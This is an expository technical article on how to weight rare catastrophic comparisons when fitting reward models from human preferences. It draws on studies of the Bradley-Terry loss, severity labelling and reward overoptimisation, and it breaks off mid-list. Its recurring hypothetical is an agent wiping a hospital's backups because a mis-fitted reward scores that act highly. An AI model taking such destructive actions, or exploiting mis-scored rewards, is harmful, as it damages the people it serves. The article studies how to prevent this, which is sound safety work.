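# Weighting rare catastrophic comparisons when fitting reward models from preferences

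## How a reward model is fitted, and where rare dangerous comparisons enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic pipeline into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

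Developers fit a reward model to comparisons, each consisting of a prompt or situation, two responses or behaviours, and a label recording which one a person or another AI model preferred. The reward model is a network that takes a situation and one behaviour and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into the score. They then train a model or agent, called the policy, to get high scores. The policy is not trained on the comparisons directly, so any information they contain about danger can reach it only through the scores.

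A comparison is dangerous if at least one of its two behaviours would cause catastrophic harm, regardless of which one the label favours. For example, suppose an agent is told to free up disk space on a hospital's server. In one behaviour it lists the largest files and asks what to delete, and in the other it wipes the backups. Such cases make up a tiny share of ordinary preference data, and standard training weights every comparison equally, so they have little influence on the fitted model. The obvious remedy is to multiply the loss on dangerous comparisons by a number larger than one. Whether that helps, and how large the number should be, depends on how the standard loss works.

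### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of behaviour A in situation $x$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap, meaning the score of the behaviour that people preferred minus the score of the other. The loss on one comparison is then

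$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta),$$

and training adjusts the network to reduce the mean of this quantity over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and that is all it is. Only differences count. Adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt changes no probability, so the data never settle whether a dangerous answer to one prompt should score below a clumsy answer to another.

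Training works by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters alters the loss fastest. For one comparison, with $r_w$ the preferred behaviour's score and $r_l$ the other's, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it out as

$$\nabla L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla (r_w - r_l).$$

The factor in front is one minus the probability that the model gives to the preference people expressed. A comparison therefore barely moves the parameters if the model already gets it right with confidence, but moves them at nearly full strength if the model gets it badly wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the same loss directly to a language model, without a separate reward model, and found that a version without the factor could make the model's output degenerate.

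*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on combining ratings with preferences, gives the loss at gaps of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The other entries below follow from the formulas.

| Reward gap | Probability of the observed preference | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.0486 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.3133 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.6931 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.3133 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.0486 | 0.953 |

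### Two hundred comparisons in a hundred thousand

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 (0.2%) are dangerous. A reward model that ranks every ordinary comparison correctly and every dangerous one backwards is 99.8% accurate. Real reward models are less accurate than that because people disagree about ordinary preferences, so the 0.2 points lost on dangerous comparisons would be hard to notice among the other errors.

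The loss is hardly more sensitive. A model that has learned nothing about danger gives both behaviours in a dangerous comparison the same score, for a loss of 0.693 each. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 200 dangerous ones then add 200 × 0.693 / 100,000, or about 0.0014, to the mean loss. If the model gives the observed preference a probability of 0.700 on every ordinary comparison, raising that to 0.701 lowers the mean loss by about as much as learning all 200 dangerous comparisons perfectly. Even if the model is confidently wrong on all 200, scoring the preferred behaviour 3 points below the other, they add only about 0.006.

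The gradient factor partly offsets the rarity of dangerous comparisons. If ordinary comparisons have a gap of 3 and dangerous ones a gap of −3, each dangerous comparison gets about 20 times the gradient weight of an ordinary one. The 200 dangerous comparisons then get roughly 4% of the total weight, instead of the 0.2% they would get if all comparisons counted equally. If ordinary comparisons have a more realistic gap of 1, the share is only 0.7%.

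Despite the small share of dangerous comparisons, a large network may have room to rank all 200 correctly without doing worse on the other 99,800, in which case equal weights do no harm. Equal weights do harm when dangerous and ordinary comparisons compete for the network's capacity or for training steps, and a developer has to check whether that is happening. Training steps can be scarce, since the most common practice, Lambert notes, is to go through the data only once to avoid overfitting. With random batches of 64 comparisons, about seven batches in eight would contain no dangerous comparison.

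The rest of the gradient, $\nabla (r_w - r_l)$, also varies between comparisons. Xie and colleagues showed that its size tends to grow with the distance between the two responses in the network's final layer. Even among pairs with nearly the same reward gap, where the model was about equally wrong, updates were larger when the responses were further apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the safety pairs were far apart, as one would expect when one response refuses a request and the other complies. Reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single mistake, were closest together and got the weakest updates.

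So a dangerous refuse-or-comply comparison may already contribute more to the training signal than its share of the data. If the pattern carries over from coding mistakes to dangerous ones, the comparisons at risk are those between two long plans that match except for one command. Adding more refusals to the data would not necessarily help with those. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about truthfulness, that when every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse refusal and miss the subtle distinctions.

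### Rarity, cost and the gap the policy needs

People use "importance" for three different properties of a dangerous comparison, and a weight that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

Rarity is the share of the dataset that a type of comparison makes up, such as 200 dangerous comparisons in 100,000. It doesn't measure harm, since comparisons about medieval poetry may be just as rare. Collecting more dangerous comparisons makes them less rare but doesn't change how harmful each mistake is.

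An ordinary preference label doesn't record how much harm would follow if the reward model ranked the pair the wrong way round and a policy acted on it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two language models and three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. Model B is slightly better on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though its gains total only 0.4 units. They also prove that no algorithm limited to such labels can pick the best model for every possible set of preferences and every set of attainable models.

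The theorem matters only when the attainable models force a trade-off between prompts. If one of them is best on every prompt, choosing it doesn't require such information. These trade-offs seem to be common. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

The gap the policy needs depends on how the policy is trained. In the standard objective the policy maximises its expected score minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The best policy under that objective, as Rafailov and colleagues set out, gives each behaviour its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the expression for one behaviour by the expression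 for another gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{dangerous})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{dangerous})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}\; e^{-g/\beta},$$

where $g$ is the safe behaviour's score minus the dangerous one's. Say the reference policy wipes the backups once for every 100 times it lists the files, and the developer wants once per million. The odds have to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes a gap of 9.2 times $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 that is a gap of only 0.92, which the Bradley-Terry model would associate with a lukewarm 72% preference. With $\beta$ at 1 the gap has to be 9.2, or 99.99%.

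Training amplifies errors in the score just as strongly. At $\beta = 0.1$, scoring a dangerous behaviour one point too high makes it about 22,000 times more likely relative to the safe one, and the agent in the example would wipe the backups 220 times for every time it listed the files. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, so these figures show the direction of training but may overstate its effect.

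The three numbers are not interchangeable. Rarity alone does not justify a weight of 500 for a comparison that is 500 times rarer than the rest. Because the policy responds exponentially to the reward gap, a mistake that does 10,000 times as much harm may need a gap of only a few points, not one 10,000 times as large. The gap that a given loss weight produces must be calculated separately.

### Why agreement does not measure severity

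The Bradley-Terry formula can also convert a preference rate into a reward gap. If 75% of people prefer A, the gap is 1.1; at 99% it is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. Almost everyone prefers that the agent not wipe the hospital's backups, so one might hope that dangerous comparisons would get large gaps without extra weighting.

Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample with two comparisons. In one, the two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both comparisons, so the reward model assigns both pairs the same gap in reward. The rate measures how reliably people prefer the same answer, which has little to do with how harmful the other answer is.

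Preference datasets rarely record the rate at which people prefer one response to the other. Whitfill and Slocum point out that they typically hold one label for each pair, and that a single label is compatible with a true rate of 60% or of 99.99%. The standard loss treats the rate as 100%. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that the model can reach this target only with an infinite gap between the two responses' scores. The loss on that comparison therefore keeps falling as the gap grows. The final gap depends on the length of training, any penalty for large scores and the effect of other comparisons on the same parameters, but not on how severe the outcome would be.

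Collecting many labels per pair would help less than it seems, because the model's predictions are very sensitive to small differences in preference rates near 0% or 100%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) derives this effect for three options. If people prefer the first option to the second 99% of the time, and the second to the third 2% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer the first to the third 67% of the time. If the first rate is 99.9% instead of 99%, the implied rate rises to 95%, and measuring that small difference well would take thousands of labels.

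Labellers may also disagree even when one option is much more dangerous. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a label as a choice made with limited time and attention. The log-odds of choosing an option equal a default tendency plus the true gap multiplied by an attention factor, which is small when the relevant difference is hard to notice. With a true gap of 6, an attention factor of 0.05 and no default tendency, the log-odds are 0.3, so people pick the safe behaviour only 57% of the time. Standard fitting treats this as near indifference. Choices alone identify only the product of attention and gap, so they cannot distinguish a pair that is close in value from one that hides a large danger. The number of labels needed to tell which behaviour is better grows with the inverse square of the attention factor, so this case needs 400 times as many labels as it would with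 full attention.

Xing's argument is mainly theoretical, but votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, give it some support. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds would sum to zero around any loop of models, and they do not. Disagreement between voters could produce the same pattern, and the votes are on everyday chat. The problem still matters for weighting, because giving the comparison above more weight would multiply the influence of a label that is wrong 43% of the time.

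### Good on average, or never catastrophic

Accuracy, mean loss and the expected score that the policy maximises are all averages. An average is the right measure for most behaviour, because a good answer on one prompt can make up for a clumsy one on another. A catastrophe is an event so bad that people would not accept it even once, so good answers elsewhere cannot offset it. The appropriate standard therefore measures the probability that the policy ever does something catastrophic separately from the reward it earns if it never does.

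The two standards can differ greatly. If a policy acts catastrophically on one task in a million, and every task is scored between 0 and 1, removing the fault would raise the policy's average score by at most a millionth. But over ten million tasks, the same policy would cause about ten catastrophes.

A system can be held to the stricter standard only if at least one policy avoids catastrophe in every situation it might meet, and someone, perhaps with AI assistance, can recognise catastrophic behaviour on inspection. Developers could then, in principle, search for situations in which their policy fails, add each one to the training data with a very low reward, and retrain until the search finds no more failures. The search is the main difficulty, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length and any practical search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

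A reward model fitted with loss weights still minimises an average loss. Weighting the 200 dangerous comparisons more heavily changes that average, and may well make it a much better one to minimise. But weights only affect comparisons already in the dataset, and they give no upper bound on how often the policy will fail in situations that nobody thought to include.

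## Checking whether equal weights neglect dangerous comparisons

A developer can check whether equal weights neglect dangerous comparisons by holding some of them out of training and reporting the reward model's accuracy and loss on them separately. This matters because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while accuracy on one category falls sharply. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a reward model built on the language model Gemma 2 9B to make it rely less on the length and formatting of answers. Overall accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. But RM-Bench includes requests that sound alarming but are harmless and should be answered. When the better response to such a request was also the longer or more heavily formatted one, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%.

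Accuracy alone can also mislead. If a reward model ranks every held-out dangerous comparison correctly, but each by a gap of only 0.1, it has perfect accuracy and a loss of 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 of a model that scores both behaviours equally. With β at 1, a gap of 0.1 lowers the policy's odds of choosing the dangerous behaviour by only about 10%.

Poor results on the held-out set can have causes other than the weights, so the developer also retrains with several weights on the dangerous comparisons to see whether the results change. For 200 dangerous comparisons in 100,000, a weight of 10 raises their share of the total weight from 0.2% to 2%, a weight of 100 raises it to 17%, and a weight of 499 raises it to half. A sweep that stops at 10 therefore tests only small shares. Each weight also needs several runs with different random seeds, because results on a narrow category vary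 more than the overall score. When Wang and colleagues trained their unweighted model five times, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but accuracy on one safety category had a standard deviation of 4. A small held-out set adds sampling error to this variation.

If accuracy on the held-out dangerous comparisons is already high at a weight of 1 and doesn't rise with the weight, this test shows no harm from equal weights. If it rises while ordinary accuracy holds steady, the dangerous comparisons were getting too little training signal, and the larger weight has almost no downside. If it rises but ordinary accuracy falls, the developer has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

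Accuracy may also stay low whatever the weight, possibly because the model has memorised the dangerous comparisons in its training set without learning what makes them dangerous. It will then rank those comparisons almost perfectly but fail on the held-out ones, and the remedy is more varied data. Another possible reason is that the labels are too unreliable for any model to score well against them.

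### Experiments on weights and data shares

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early version of this sweep at Anthropic. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into using toxic language or helping with things like a bank robbery, and at each turn they marked the more harmful of two responses. The training loss was

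$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmlessness}},$$

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10.

Bai and colleagues found that mean accuracy, the plain average of accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. One would expect roughly this from the counts alone. The data held 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness one, so if λ multiplies the loss on each harmlessness comparison, a value of 2.2 gives both kinds the same total weight, as mean accuracy does. The result shows that a loss weight can move a reward model towards the balance its developer cares about, but it gives no reason to use 2 or 3 on a different dataset.

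Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased the helpfulness error by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues also say that accuracy fell by the same amounts, so these figures are presumably percentage points.

The team also varied the data instead of the loss. They kept the training set at 42,000 comparisons and changed the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if a model that has learned to prefer helpful answers also prefers answers that help with the bank robbery. Larger models were again less sensitive to the mixture. Their mean accuracy rose steeply once the data included some of both kinds and then stayed fairly flat, while the smallest models' accuracy peaked clearly near the middle of the range.

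These experiments give direct evidence about weights and data shares in reward models, but harmlessness comparisons made up 31% of the full dataset, far more than a rare catastrophic tail would. Even the mixture with 10% harmlessness comparisons had 4,200 of them, while a 0.2% tail in a dataset of that size would have 84. The curves have no points between zero and 10%.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models with the plain loss on the public version of the same data. Harmlessness comparisons make up a little over a quarter of that version by Bai and colleagues' counts. The 54 models cover every combination of six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three random seeds, and three training sets: helpfulness only, harmlessness only, and both. The table gives average accuracy on parts of RewardBench,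 where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse requests from the Do Not Answer set | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| Answer harmless requests with alarming words | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

With equal weights, the models trained on both kinds of data were below chance on dangerous requests, even though harmlessness comparisons were not rare. The harmlessness-only models did far better, but they preferred a refusal almost regardless of the request (last row). Their accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what the same networks could achieve when trained on both kinds of data, since a mixed model has the harder task of telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A developer who trains a model on dangerous comparisons alone,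 to see what accuracy is achievable, should check whether it also prefers refusals almost regardless of the request.

Model size mattered here too. On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the mixed model with 135 million parameters scored 64%, about 6 points below the specialised models of the same size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the mixed model scored 73%, and the gap was about 1 point.

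Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the problem to neurons that both objectives use. They took the most active tenth of neurons in each specialised model and found an overlap of about 50%, against 30% for neurons picked at random. They then copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialised model into a mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, the activations from the two models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks there was hardly any pattern. This is some evidence that helpful and harmless comparisons compete for the same parts of a small network, and equal weights can do harm when they do. But Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary the loss weights, so their experiment does not show whether a larger weight would have fixed the refusals.

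### When a majority outvotes a minority

A reward model can also get a comparison wrong because labelers disagree and most of them choose the wrong ordering. Lin and Brown (2026) prove in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that when one group supplies more than a certain share of the data, the reward model's ordering fully matches that group's.

Their proof starts from an earlier theorem about what a Bradley-Terry model learns from a mixed crowd. Given unlimited data, it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which an option beats all the alternatives. In Lin and Brown's setting the options are trajectories, meaning whole sequences of an agent's states and actions. Let $T$ be the number of trajectories and $p$ the majority group's share of the data. Take any two trajectories whose order is in dispute, and let $N$ be the smallest number of other trajectories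 that the majority ever places between such a pair. The majority then adds at least $p(1+N)$ to the total in favour of its own order, and everyone else together can subtract at most $(1-p)(T-1)$. The majority must win if

$$p(1+N) > (1-p)(T-1), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{T-1}{T+N}.$$

With only two trajectories, the threshold is one half, as in an ordinary majority vote. If the majority places some disputed pair next to each other, so that $N$ is 0, the threshold rises to 90% for ten trajectories and 99.8% for 500. At these shares the majority is certain to win everywhere, though it may well win at lower shares too.

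Lin and Brown tested this in simulated control tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. In one task, the majority wanted an agent to stand still and the minority wanted it to run, but both wanted it to avoid certain areas. The fitted reward model scored the majority's favoured trajectories too highly relative to the minority's. It also scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, as a companion theorem predicts. The theorem assumes that the penalty for unsafe behaviour is so large that no user's other goals can outweigh it. All users then prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and with unlimited data the model ranks every such pair correctly.

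When everyone recognises a danger, such as wiping a hospital's backups, a majority of labellers doesn't outvote a minority, even if few comparisons show that danger. The risk is in comparisons where most labellers would pick the dangerous behaviour, perhaps because it looks quicker or more helpful, and only a few specialists notice the harm. Multiplying the loss on the specialists' labels would then work like raising their share of the data.

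Both theorems apply to rarity only by analogy. They concern users who conflict or agree, and a Borda count averages over all alternatives equally, as if people compared dangerous trajectories as often as any others. A dataset with 200 dangerous comparisons in 100,000 violates that assumption. The result also matters less if the reward model can infer from the prompt whose preferences apply. Bai and colleagues suggest that their models may have done something like this, in effect classifying a request as ordinary or harmful before scoring the responses, and that larger models may have done it better.

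### A small average error and a very bad policy

Because policy training amplifies errors in the score, even a reward model with very low error on its training distribution can produce a terrible policy. Suppose the hospital agent has three options, with these made-up rewards:

| Behaviour | Share of the training data | True reward | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what to delete | 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
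| Deletes temporary files | 39.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wipes the backups | 0.2% | −10 | 1.5 |

Weighted by how common each behaviour is, the average error is 0.002 × 11.5, or 0.023. The model correctly ranks 99.2% of pairs of different behaviours drawn at random from this data. Yet a policy that always picks the highest-scoring behaviour wipes the backups every time. If that behaviour were 100 times rarer in the data, the average error would fall to 0.00023 but the policy would still wipe the backups every time, so no threshold for average error, however strict, rules out this failure.

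A penalty for drifting from the reference policy helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose the reference policy chooses the three behaviours as often as they occur in the data. With the same reward model, the best policy under the standard objective then wipes the backups 0.35% of the time when the penalty coefficient β is 1, 31% when β is 0.1, and 99% when β is 0.05.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a version of this for reward models fitted to preferences. It constructs a one-step decision problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. As a remedy, it studies a pessimistic policy, which *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes as maximising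 the lowest reward still plausible given the data, instead of the best single estimate. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an example of how actions with little data can mislead a policy. One action has an average reward of 0.99, and all the others have an average of 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each bad one. If rewards are either 0 or 1, about one bad action in a hundred will receive a reward of 1 on its only trial. With 1,000 bad actions, at least one almost certainly will, and a policy that picks the action with the highest observed average will choose it over the good action. The example uses directly observed rewards, so it is an analogy for preference data. The large number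 of actions is less contrived than it looks, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations.

Preference datasets tend to have the same uneven coverage. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) considers data that covers nearly optimal responses well and bad responses poorly, and points out that badly estimated preferences for the poorly covered responses can mislead the policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) quantifies coverage and shows that data can cover the best policy far better than the full set of policies an optimiser might consider. A reward model can then be unreliable about the bad behaviour that training may lead to, even if it is reliable about good behaviour.

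A separate test on dangerous comparisons would reveal the mistake in the table, because the model gets every comparison with wiped backups wrong. But it would reveal only mistakes about dangers that someone has included in the held-out set. Loss weights are also limited by the data, because they increase a comparison's influence without adding information. If the dataset shows a behaviour only once, a weight of 100 mostly makes the model more confident in that one label.

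### The case for equal weights

Equal weights are probably often enough, because the gradient factor already favours misranked comparisons, and does so more as the model fits the rest of the data. If the ordinary comparisons have a gap of 5 and the 200 dangerous ones a gap of −3, the dangerous ones get about 22% of the total gradient weight, up from 4% when the ordinary gaps are 3. But this example is favourable to equal weights, because a gap of 5 implies that people agree 99.3% of the time, and on most ordinary comparisons they agree less often. In the helpful and harmless data, for instance, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

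Pretrained language models may also need few examples to recognise a clear danger, because they have already read a lot about dangerous things. Bai and colleagues tested this with a detector that flags prompts whose internal representations differ from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. They measured the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher outlier score than a random ordinary one. The best detector reached about 0.85 without any harmful examples, and ten examples raised the largest model's result to 0.94. However, recognising a harmful prompt is easier than ranking two responses to it, so this result is only an analogy for reward modelling.

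Wang and colleagues' unweighted 9-billion-parameter model provides more direct evidence. In only about 3% of its training pairs, the preferred response was a refusal and the other was not. Yet on requests that a model should refuse, it ranked the refusal higher 97% to 99% of the time. A larger weight could therefore have improved almost nothing for this kind of danger at that share of the training pairs. But this success may not carry over to pairs of nearly identical plans, which tend to get weaker updates than pairs that contrast refusing with complying.

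The smaller effect of weights in large models is limited evidence for equal weights. A tenfold weight lowered the helpfulness accuracy of Bai and colleagues' largest model by only 1.5 points, which suggests that equal weights are fine, but also that a developer could use a larger weight with little loss of accuracy. It could equally mean that weights have little effect of any kind in a network large enough to fit all its training data.

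Still, a small part of the data can have a large influence. *SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models represent safety, flipped the labels on a small fraction of preference pairs. When it selected the pairs by reward score, raising the share of flipped labels from 0.5% to 5% lowered the safety score from 90 to 78. The score for ordinary chat fell further, from 89 to 58, so the damage was not specific to safety.

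Wang and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of weights better. To explain why their model had stopped favoring answers to harmless but alarming requests, they looked for training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. They found 2,112 such pairs, less than 3% of the data. Their method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and given more than a quarter of them negative weights, which it implemented by swapping the labels. When they reset all these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13.

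Changing the weights on a small share of the comparisons can therefore have a large effect, even in a model with 9 billion parameters. The experiment tested lower weights and reversed labels on pairs that teach a model not to refuse too much. Raising the weight on dangerous comparisons that a model already ranks correctly by a wide margin would probably have much less effect, because their gradients are already small.

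## Labelling which comparisons are dangerous, and how severe they are

Before setting weights, a developer needs to know whether each behaviour would be dangerous on its own and how much harm it would do, as well as which one people preferred.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) presents a dataset with records of this kind. Annotators noted whether each response was safe, which of 19 kinds of harm it involved and how severe the harm would be. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

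The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings can conflict. In one example from the dataset, a user asks how to hack into a government database, and both responses explain how to do it with phishing emails. The annotators rated both as severe harm, but found the first more helpful and the second less harmful. If the dataset held only the helpfulness ranking, a weight of 50 on this comparison would push the reward model 50 times as hard towards the better hacking instructions.

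Before weighting a comparison, a developer has to check which behaviour its label favours. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety alignment, uses data with a helpfulness preference for each comparison and a separate safe-or-unsafe label for each response. A developer with such data can find all the comparisons in which the preferred response is the unsafe one. They can then relabel them to favour the safe response, or keep the helpfulness labels and use a separate cost model to account for the danger.

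### What each type of pair can teach

A pair with one safe and one dangerous behaviour directly teaches the reward model the most important preference, for example for listing the largest files over wiping the backups. A pair of safe behaviours teaches it ordinary quality. Such a pair also guards against excessive refusal if one response answers a harmless request that sounds alarming and the other refuses.

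Pairs of two dangerous behaviours are harder to use because they can teach the reward model which behaviour is worse, but not to prefer a safe alternative to either. Suppose one plan deletes a month of the hospital's backups and the other deletes all of them. A label favouring the first plan only separates the two scores, so both plans could still score higher than asking what to delete.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a safety reward model, based on the language model Llama 2 7B, partly on a version of Ji and colleagues' data with more than 300,000 comparisons. In preliminary experiments, the model did worse on their own test set when the training data included pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, though they don't report how much worse. When they read these pairs, they found that it tended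 to be hard to tell which response was safer, and they suspected that the labels were adding noise. They kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The choice of test may explain part of the result, because ranking two unsafe responses correctly would add little to the score on a test made up mostly of safe-unsafe pairs.

Severity comparisons did help Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), who filtered them first, in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. Their reward model reads a written safety policy along with the conversation. To build the comparisons, they had a language model list the kinds of content within each harm category, sort them by severity, and write policies that banned only the worst few kinds or progressively more of them. Each comparison pairs the same conversation with a stricter and a more lenient policy, and the reward model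 must learn which policy the response is safer under.

The language model didn't always write the policies as instructed, so Jiang and colleagues tested each pair on real conversations. Anything that breaks the lenient policy should also break the strict one, and they kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that this held more than 95% of the time.

All else equal, adding these comparisons raised accuracy at ordering severity from 58% to 76% on one set of held-out policy pairs and from 57% to 66% on another. Accuracy on comparisons between actual responses also rose, from 66% to 77%. Two of the authors checked 100 of the retained pairs and agreed with the intended order on 85%. Results got worse when Jiang and colleagues changed the loss to require a larger fixed gap between the two scores. They attributed this to the filter, which establishes which policy is stricter but not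 by how much.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because one team used every pair and the other used only pairs with a reliable order. Zhang and colleagues themselves applied a similar filter to the AI-rated part of their data, keeping only pairs whose safety ratings differed by at least 3 points on a five-point scale. A developer with severity labels can do the same by keeping dangerous-dangerous pairs whose severity clearly differs and dropping the near-ties, or at least giving them no extra weight.

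### Severity scales

Ji and colleagues define three severity levels by the size of the harm and who would have to deal with it. The last column shows their examples for cybercrime.

| Level | Harm | Response needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, nothing illegal | Simple personal measures | Online pranks |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage, possibly including individual deaths, but usually without severe long-term consequences | Government or professional agencies | Hacking a small business's servers |
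| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or very large economic or environmental losses | National or international resources | Hacking vital national infrastructure |

On this scale, wiping one hospital's backups would probably count as moderate, even if a patient died as a result, so a developer who put extra weight only on severe comparisons would give none to a comparison involving that act.

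*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, uses different severity bands. It gives 0 to benign requests, 1–3 to minor and reversible harm, 4–6 to irreversible harm short of death, and 7–10 to lethal or catastrophic harm. A patient's death would put the hospital case in the top band, together with catastrophes that kill thousands. But the scale rates the intent behind a request, not the response, so a developer who copied the scores into a preference dataset would give a refusal and a full set of instructions the same severity.

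The most useful boundary for weighting may be between harms that people would trade off against other goals and harms that they would not. Lin and Brown quantify this boundary by showing that a penalty for an unsafe step is sure to outweigh every user's other goals if it exceeds $2L\,r_{\max}$, where $L$ is the number of steps in a trajectory and $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward that any user assigns to a step. With 20 steps and absolute rewards of at most 1, any penalty above 40 is enough.

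Annotators also have to apply a scale consistently, which is harder than writing one. Ji and colleagues' definition of minor harm excludes anything illegal, yet their annotation guide rates a response that advises beating up a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor. The guide also lists questions to treat as unmarkable, including those that need expert knowledge of coding or computer science and those whose responses barely differ. These rules make sense for chat data, but they could remove the comparisons that worry agent developers, such as two long plans that match except for one destructive command.

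People can't read 100,000 comparisons closely to find 200 dangerous ones, so a developer will probably screen them with a model first. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels that separates safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy. It is less reliable at identifying severe cases, catching 64% of them and wrongly labelling 2.65% of other cases as severe. If these rates held for the developer's data, the classifier would find 128 of the 200 dangerous comparisons, miss 72 and wrongly flag about 2,600 others, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

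False alarms would probably be less common in ordinary data than in Ji and colleagues' data, most of which comes from prompts written to elicit harm. Someone should still check the flags before using them to set weights. At a weight of 50, 2,600 unchecked false alarms would count as much as 130,000 ordinary comparisons, which is more than the whole dataset contains.

### Putting the reason into the label

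Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tried recording danger in the preference label itself. They used a car-racing game in which driving onto the grass counted as unsafe. They trained a neural network on 600 recorded episodes to simulate the game. A person then drove in this simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and afterwards judged pairs of short clips from those drives.

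For each pair, the person answered whether the first clip was safe and whether the second was. They gave a preference only if both were safe. The answers set a label between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the reward model should assign to the better clip winning:

- 1 if one clip was safe and the other unsafe
- 0.75 if both were safe and the person preferred one
- 0.5 if both were safe and the person had no preference
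- 0.5 if both were unsafe

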